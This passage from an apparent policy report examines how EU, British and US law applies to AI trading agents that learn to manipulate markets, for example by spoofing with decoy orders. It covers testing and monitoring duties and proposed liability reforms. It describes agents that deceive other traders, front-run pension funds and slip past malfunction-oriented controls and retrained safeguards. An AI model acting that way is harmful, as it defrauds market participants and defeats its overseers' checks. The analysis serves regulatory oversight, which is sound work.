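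The agent in the example probably meets this definition on its first day. Its large buy orders suggest demand that doesn't exist, and Article 12 mentions algorithmic strategies that place and cancel orders in ways that create misleading signals. As a legal person, the firm can be fined directly. National law must set the maximum fine for a company at no less than €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover.

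The article also bans manipulating the calculation of a benchmark, so it could cover an agent that misleads no other trader but trades at a loss to move a published average. Spreading false information, however, is banned only if the person knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false. The owner's knowledge therefore becomes relevant again if an agent can also post on social media.

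A false social media post can move prices. The Dutch markets regulator, AFM, cites a post from April 2025 in which an account with just over 1,100 followers claimed that President Trump was considering a pause on tariffs. Within minutes, the S&P 500 share index swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%. AFM thinks regulators may need to reinterpret the words "any other behaviour" so that they clearly cover poisoned data and misinformation aimed at trading programs.

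Intent still matters in criminal cases. A separate EU directive requires countries to criminalise manipulation only when it is serious and intentional, although they can go further. The firm in the example might therefore face a large fine without anyone facing prison, which seems reasonable if nobody knew about the manipulation.

Britain kept the text of Article 12 after it left the EU, so the firm would probably be in breach there too. The main British criminal offence of creating a misleading impression requires that a person intended to create that impression. In 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority, which enforces both, said it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones.

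An effects-based definition doesn't settle every case. The Norwegian judges agreed that the two day traders met a similar definition, but the majority acquitted them.

### Azzutti's criticism of EU law

Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, assesses EU law less favourably. He distinguishes four situations by how far people are involved: an AI trader may be the victim of manipulation, do damage through ordinary malfunctions, be deliberately misused by a person, or manipulate the market on its own. The last causes most of the legal difficulty, because the usual concepts of causation, negligence and intent assume that a person could foresee what would happen.

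Azzutti recommends a clearer definition of manipulation, centred on harm, with several layers of criminal and administrative liability. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* similarly proposes replacing the intent-based assessment of manipulation with a new definition and test.

Article 12 already concentrates on effects, but the criminal rules still depend on intent, and national authorities can apply the same text differently. Azzutti points out that manipulators can work across several exchanges and countries, while supervision remains divided between them. He therefore proposes a shared EU system for surveillance across markets. For the agent in the example, detection may well be a bigger obstacle to enforcement than the legal definition.

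### Duties that apply before anyone manipulates

EU law also regulates how firms build and run trading programs. The main rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6. They include the following duties:

- **Testing.** A firm must test a program before using it, and again after any material change, in an environment separate from live trading.
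- **Limits on orders.** Automatic controls must block orders with extreme prices or sizes, cap the number of messages, and stop a strategy that keeps repeating itself.
- **Monitoring.** Staff must watch trading in real time, and an automated system must look for signs of manipulation.
- **Switching off.** The firm must be able to cancel all of its waiting orders at once.
- **Records.** High-frequency traders must keep a time-stamped record of every order, including cancelled ones, for five years.
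- **Review.** The firm must assess its own systems and compliance every year.

Article 5(4) also requires a firm's testing methods to ensure that its programs do not behave "in an unintended manner". A firm that says it never intended its agent to spoof has a better defence against an American spoofing charge, but it also comes close to admitting that the agent behaved in an unintended manner. A regulator would still have to show that the firm's testing methods were inadequate.

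Many of these controls are designed for programs that malfunction, so they would not catch a spoofing agent. Stress tests check whether a system can handle twice its recent peak in messages and trades. Limits on order size stop a trader from accidentally selling a thousand times too much, but a decoy order can be no larger than the firm's ordinary orders. Tests that replay old market data would also miss spoofing, because the recorded traders cannot react to the agent's orders. The most useful safeguards are therefore surveillance of the agent's actual orders and tests against simulated traders that react to them.

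### ESMA's expectations for 2026

In February 2026 ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which explains how national supervisors should apply these rules. The briefing is not binding, but it shows what supervisors are likely to ask for. It says firms should consider testing again after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

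A firm can't run a full set of tests after every update to an agent that learns from each trade, so in practice it would probably freeze the agent between tests. A frozen agent is easier to check, but it also gives a manipulator a fixed target to practise against, as the attacks on KataGo showed. A testing rule meant to stop an agent from becoming a manipulator could therefore make that agent easier to exploit.

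ESMA says that a firm that buys or rents a trading program remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the trading rules, and must be able to suspend the program without the supplier's consent. The rules cover a program that chooses the price, size or timing of orders, even if a trader approves each one. The firm must also be able to explain how AI affects its programs' decisions, and its compliance staff must understand, at least in general terms, how the programs work.

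The EU's AI Act adds little here. ESMA notes that trading programs are not currently among the high-risk uses that face the Act's strictest obligations, although the list is reviewed every year. In *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, the law firm Macfarlanes points out that ESMA also asks firms, in the same briefing, to consider the particular risks of reinforcement learning when they set their order limits. Macfarlanes adds that British firms must follow similar rules.

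In *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl called the existing safeguards obsolete. They argued for requirements that depend on the risk of each kind of AI and cover its whole life, including design and retraining. ESMA's attention to retraining meets part of this criticism, but its guidance is still based on rules written for programs in general.

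### Proof that safeguards last

The AFM used learned spoofing as one of its main examples in April 2026, and it doubts that building a safeguard into an agent is enough. A penalty in the reward may not fully remove the harmful behaviour, and later training may weaken the protection it gives. The AFM therefore wants firms to be able to show that their safeguards still work after deployment and after every retraining. At a minimum, firms would document each version of the model, its retraining history, any changes to its objective, and each human intervention. Supervisors would monitor how the agent trades in the live market rather than rely on the existence of a safeguard.

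A firm could produce such evidence by keeping a fixed set of test markets, some with traders that react to decoys and some without, and running every new version of the agent in all of them. Large orders that appeared only in the markets with traders that react would be a strong warning sign. Any detector used in these tests should be one the agent has never trained against.

AFM also insists that firms "remain fully accountable for the outcomes of their systems", however complex those systems are. This makes the firm answerable for its agent but leaves open which outcomes are unlawful. AFM's other main example shows why that question matters.

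A learned agent that buys ahead of a pension fund sends no false signal, so Article 12 probably doesn't apply, and American manipulation law wouldn't normally prohibit it either. Large investors already defend themselves by splitting their orders or moving to less transparent venues, but the AFM is concerned that adaptive agents will learn to get around these defences. The AFM asks for further discussion with the industry and other regulators and does not propose a ban. That caution seems right, because it would be very hard to prohibit predicting other people's orders without also prohibiting skilled trading.

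### Comparing the reforms

Lawmakers who want to cover unintended manipulation have several options, which differ in what a regulator has to prove.

| Rule | What must be proved | Who pays | Honest conduct at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects-based liability | orders gave a misleading signal or caused an abnormal price | the firm that used the agent | frequent cancellation and unusually large trades |
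| Strict liability for losses | the agent caused the losses | the firm, even if it took every precaution | any use of learned agents, especially by small firms |
| Negligence in testing | reasonable tests would have revealed the problem | the firm if it was careless, otherwise the victims | little trading, but testing becomes slower and more expensive |
| Licensing or compulsory audits | the firm had no licence or failed an audit | every firm, before any harm occurs | entry by small firms and experiments with new methods |

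Effects-based liability suits the spoofing agent because the exchange's records contain the evidence. It is harder to apply fairly because signals can be misleading to different degrees. A market maker that withdraws its orders when news breaks has also shown interest that then disappeared, and it may quote less if it fears an investigation each time. Regulators can reduce the risk of deterring market makers by looking for repeated patterns and checking whether the firm profited on the other side of the market.

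Strict liability would give firms the strongest reason to be careful, but the damages could far exceed what they gained, as they would have for the spoofing agent in *Learning Not to Spoof*. A court would also need to estimate what traders would have lost without the manipulation, because otherwise the firm would have to compensate them for losses from ordinary competition.

A negligence rule encourages firms to check whether their agents manipulate markets, which a rule based on intent can discourage by rewarding ignorance. However, a reasonable test is hard to define. Courts would probably rely on industry practice, which barely exists for learned agents, and a firm might pass by running the usual tests in a market that couldn't react to its agent. ESMA's briefing and AFM's list of records could help set a standard. Under a negligence rule, if a careful firm's agent still spoofed, the victims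 would bear the loss.

Licensing and audits can be applied before anyone is harmed, which is an advantage, but they work only if the auditor has a reliable test. A regret audit could fail the agent being manipulated and pass the manipulator. A licence based on such a test would impose costs on every firm without giving traders much protection.

A combination of these approaches looks better than any one alone. Regulators could fine firms for misleading effects, base the size of the fine partly on how well the firm had tested and monitored its agent, and reserve prison for people who knew about the manipulation. The EU's written rules already include much of this. The US could move closer to it by extending supervision duties to more trading firms. That would leave the spoofing ban's intent requirement in place for criminal cases.

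### Agent markets outside finance

These rules depend on features of financial markets that many other markets lack. An exchange is a single venue that can exclude traders. It keeps a common record of orders and can identify the account that placed each one, and a supervisor oversees it. The table compares exchanges with other places where agents trade.

| Market | Venue | Common record | Identified participants | Supervisor |
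|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock or futures exchange | yes | every order and cancellation | yes, through their brokers | the exchange and a public regulator |
| Shopping platform | yes | held privately by the platform | usually the sellers, but not their agents | mainly the platform |
| Trading pools on Ethereum | yes, run by software | public | only account addresses | often none |
| Two agents bargaining directly | no | only each side's own messages | not necessarily | none with access to the messages |

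The EU has already introduced these features in wholesale energy markets. Its regulation bans manipulation of electricity and gas trading, requires participants to register, and has a public agency collect their trades and orders. But energy has relatively few professional traders, and registering every shopping agent would cost much more.

Identity is the easiest gap to fill. The EU's Digital Services Act and the American INFORM Consumers Act already require online marketplaces to collect and check information about many of their sellers, but this information doesn't show which agent acted for a seller or whether two sellers use the same one. For financial markets, AFM proposes that every agent able to place or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company responsible for it. Any agents it creates would inherit its regulatory status. A shopping platform could adopt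 the same rule, making it harder for a dishonest seller to return under a new name, as sellers did in the simulated market that Lei and colleagues studied.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs for AI agents in general. Logs would help with schemes such as the pump-and-dump described earlier, in which each message and order looked ordinary. But a complete log of private negotiations would reveal what people want and how much they can pay, and whoever held the log could exploit them. Deposits on sellers' claims need less information, because a seller that lies loses money even if nobody knows who it is.

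A trading venue can also form without anyone planning it. The AFM describes agents that deal directly with each other until they function as a market with many buyers and sellers. Such a network may need authorisation as a trading venue under EU law if the agents trade financial instruments, but would face no equivalent requirement if they trade contractors' services or second-hand goods.

The definition of the offence is harder to carry over. Article 12 concerns false signals about a public price, and two agents bargaining over a bicycle have no public price to distort. Negotiators are also generally allowed to conceal how much they are willing to pay. Consumer law fits fake reviews and awards better. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices without proving intent, but the test is whether they are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It is unclear how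 that test applies when a false claim misleads only the consumer's software.

The law would be even harder to apply to pricing attacks like those Rocher and colleagues simulated, because the attacks involve no deception and no agreement between the firms for competition law to prohibit.

Supervision may be the hardest feature to supply. The platform is the obvious supervisor because it has the records and can exclude a dishonest agent immediately, but it also earns money from the trades and may sell its own products. If the platform's owner exploits the sellers' algorithms, as in the marketplace that Collina and colleagues analysed, the supervisor is the manipulator, and only an outsider with access to the platform's records could detect the manipulation.
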